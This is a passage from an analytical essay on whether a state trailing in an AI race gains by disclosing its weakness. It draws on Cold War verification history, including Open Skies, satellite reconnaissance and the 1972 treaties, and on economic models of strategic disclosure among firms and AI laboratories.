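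In another Perry World House chapter, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe are pessimistic about verifying limits on AI. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are very similar and very widespread. Inspectors would therefore need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using them, whereas an inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's other forces. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to give military AI distinct hardware or safety protocols, so that outsiders can tell it from civilian AI. A trailing state could then open its commercial AI and keep its military AI closed, though the leader would worry most about the latter.

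Their pessimism applies less to a state that only wants to correct an exaggerated estimate of its progress. A leader that thinks its rival might be one month behind may relax if good evidence makes six months more likely, even if one month remains possible. Verifying a ban on dangerous AI would take much stronger evidence.

### From Open Skies to agreed satellite observation

In July 1955, at a summit in Geneva, President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military facilities and let each other photograph them from the air. The Soviet Union rejected this "Open Skies" offer as a cover for spying. The terms were the same for both countries, but the Soviet Union had more secrecy to lose because much about the American military was already public. The Soviet Union was also behind in long-range bombers and nuclear weapons.

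Refusal didn't prevent American surveillance for long. U-2 flights began the next year, and the CORONA satellites soon revealed how few long-range missiles Moscow had. In 1962 Soviet diplomats tried to get the United Nations to condemn spying from space. They dropped the demand in 1963, by which time Moscow had its own reconnaissance satellites.

In 1964 the United States proposed freezing both sides' strategic forces, with inspections to check compliance. The Soviet Union refused the inspections, and some American officials privately didn't want Soviet inspectors in American factories. By the end of the decade, missile silos could be counted reliably from satellite images, so inspections no longer seemed necessary. Negotiators also switched from proposing limits on missiles to proposing limits on launchers, because the images showed silos but not always what was in them.

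In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an interim agreement on offensive missiles. In both, each side promised not to interfere with the other's "national technical means of verification", which included satellites, and not to deliberately conceal its forces in ways that impeded verification. The Soviet Union thus accepted much of the observation it had rejected in 1955, though from space and without foreign inspectors on its soil.

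Becoming visible to the Americans both hurt and helped Moscow. By 1961 it could no longer bluff about its missiles, and satellite photographs gave American planners better targets. American arms control officials thought in 1963 that Moscow's main worry about inspections was that they would expose targets. But the United States didn't attack, even in the early 1960s, when the Soviet force was both visible and small. And without satellites, Moscow probably couldn't have got limits on American missile defenses.

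The growth of the Soviet arsenal makes it hard to attribute the good outcome to visibility. Moscow had four deployed ICBM launchers in 1961 and well over 1,300 by the time it signed the 1972 agreements. The United States could no longer hope to destroy that force in a surprise attack, even if it knew where every silo was. Moscow accepted observation after the locations of its sites had become much less useful to an attacker, so the agreements provide little evidence about whether a weak state can safely do the same.

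The missile defense treaty does not prove that satellite photographs reassured the United States. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration had several aims for the treaty, including gaining an advantage. The United States might therefore have wanted it even if the photographs had done nothing to reassure it.

Satellites showed the launchers Moscow had already built but not how many more it planned. American forecasts in the 1960s were far too low, and Moscow caught up. It hadn't chosen this combination of visible forces and hidden plans, but it is close to what a fast-improving trailing state would want.

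### What models of firms suggest

Most formal work on announcing progress concerns firms that reveal strength. A trailing state would be revealing weakness, so these results may not apply to it, and sometimes the opposite conclusion does.

In *Revealing Private Information in a Patent Race*, Kocourek found that a firm gains from revealing a breakthrough only if its rival has not revealed one and research is costly. The news is meant to make the rival quit, and a rival whose research is cheap has little reason to. A trailing state that admits it has had no breakthrough may hope that the leader will slow down, but it isn't trying to make the leader quit.

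The milestones that Shao and colleagues (2026) study can also encourage rivals. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) describes a similar model in which early success always helps the opponent by showing that the first stage is fairly easy. Conversely, the leader might conclude from a trailing state's failures that a problem is hard and that it needn't hurry. This would work only for problems the leader hadn't already solved.

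*Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) finds that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing their advances. If states behave similarly, those that expect AI to decide the balance of power will be the most secretive. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (Zhang, 2024) predicts that a competitor's interim success will either deter or encourage a drug company, depending on how strong that competitor is in the race. The leader's response to news of a trailing state's progress may likewise depend on how strong it already thought that state was.

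*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) notes that safety research is largely separate from performance research, so developers can share their safety research without revealing their work on performance. But in Ding's model, even a safety warning can make a competitor speed up.

Ding also considers what happens if a laboratory can send its warning confidentially to the people who will fix the problem. In one example, the chance that a competitor speeds up after a public warning falls from 61% to 8% when this option exists. Going public gives a laboratory a payoff 0.25 higher than reporting confidentially, but if a competitor speeds up, an advanced laboratory's payoff falls by 3. If the chance of that were above 0.25/3, or about 8%, all advanced laboratories would report confidentially. Public warnings would then come only from less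 advanced laboratories, and competitors would have no reason to speed up in response.

Ding's confidential channel keeps the news from the rival. A trailing state that wants to calm the leader needs the leader to hear the news, but may want to keep it from its own allies, investors and citizens. Private talks between the two governments might make this possible, though the leader could leak an admission of weakness whenever that suited it.

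### Why an admission of weakness may not be believed

If claiming to be weak calms the leader, a weak state has reason to do it, but so does a strong state that wants time to finish its work. Suppose the leader thinks there is a 30% chance that the trailing state is strong. If weak states always claim to be weak and strong states do so nine times in ten, the claim lowers the leader's estimate only to 28%. If the state also provides evidence that a strong state could fake only one time in ten, the estimate falls to 4%.

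Leaders believe admissions more readily when they can check them. American intelligence accepted Khrushchev's low 1960 figure for the size of his armed forces only after checking its own figure. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a warning between two AI laboratories is likewise most credible when the rival is close to verifying the evidence itself. A laboratory can also undermine trust by choosing evidence that makes a danger look worse. A state that published only its failures would invite the same suspicion.

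This is a problem for Chinese executives who say they are behind. American analysts can partly check the executives' claims about chips, but not their claims about unreleased models.

### Going first or together

A trailing state that discloses first can't take the information back if the leader gives nothing in return. In the earlier example of developers that hold back finished models, if only China revealed its delay, Washington could work out the real gap exactly, while Beijing would still know only that the gap was between 7 and 12 months. Both governments could work out the real gap if the US revealed its delay too.

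Exchanging information in small steps limits what a state loses if the other side stops. Mueller thinks positive incentives work best when the benefits continue only as long as each side behaves well. Two governments could first disclose the dates on which their best internal models passed an agreed test, and disclose their compute only if both had kept their word. This approach suits locations less well, because revealing even one important site may help a saboteur. More information also isn't always safer, because in some cases that Fudenberg and Koh model, slightly better monitoring makes each side wait for the other to stop.

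According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), uncertainty caused by a change of leadership or social unrest can make arms control possible. The Soviet Union changed its position on missile inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985.

A trailing state can disclose more safely if it waits until it is strong, as Moscow did, but by then the leader may have already paid for most of its own programme. Disclosing early could save both sides more money, but it shows the leader that its rival is still weak. Revealing that weakness is less dangerous for China than it was for the Soviet Union in 1955, because China's nuclear arsenal discourages an open attack even if its AI is far behind. China therefore risks less by revealing how capable its models are than by revealing where it trains them, since a saboteur could use the locations without starting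 an open war.
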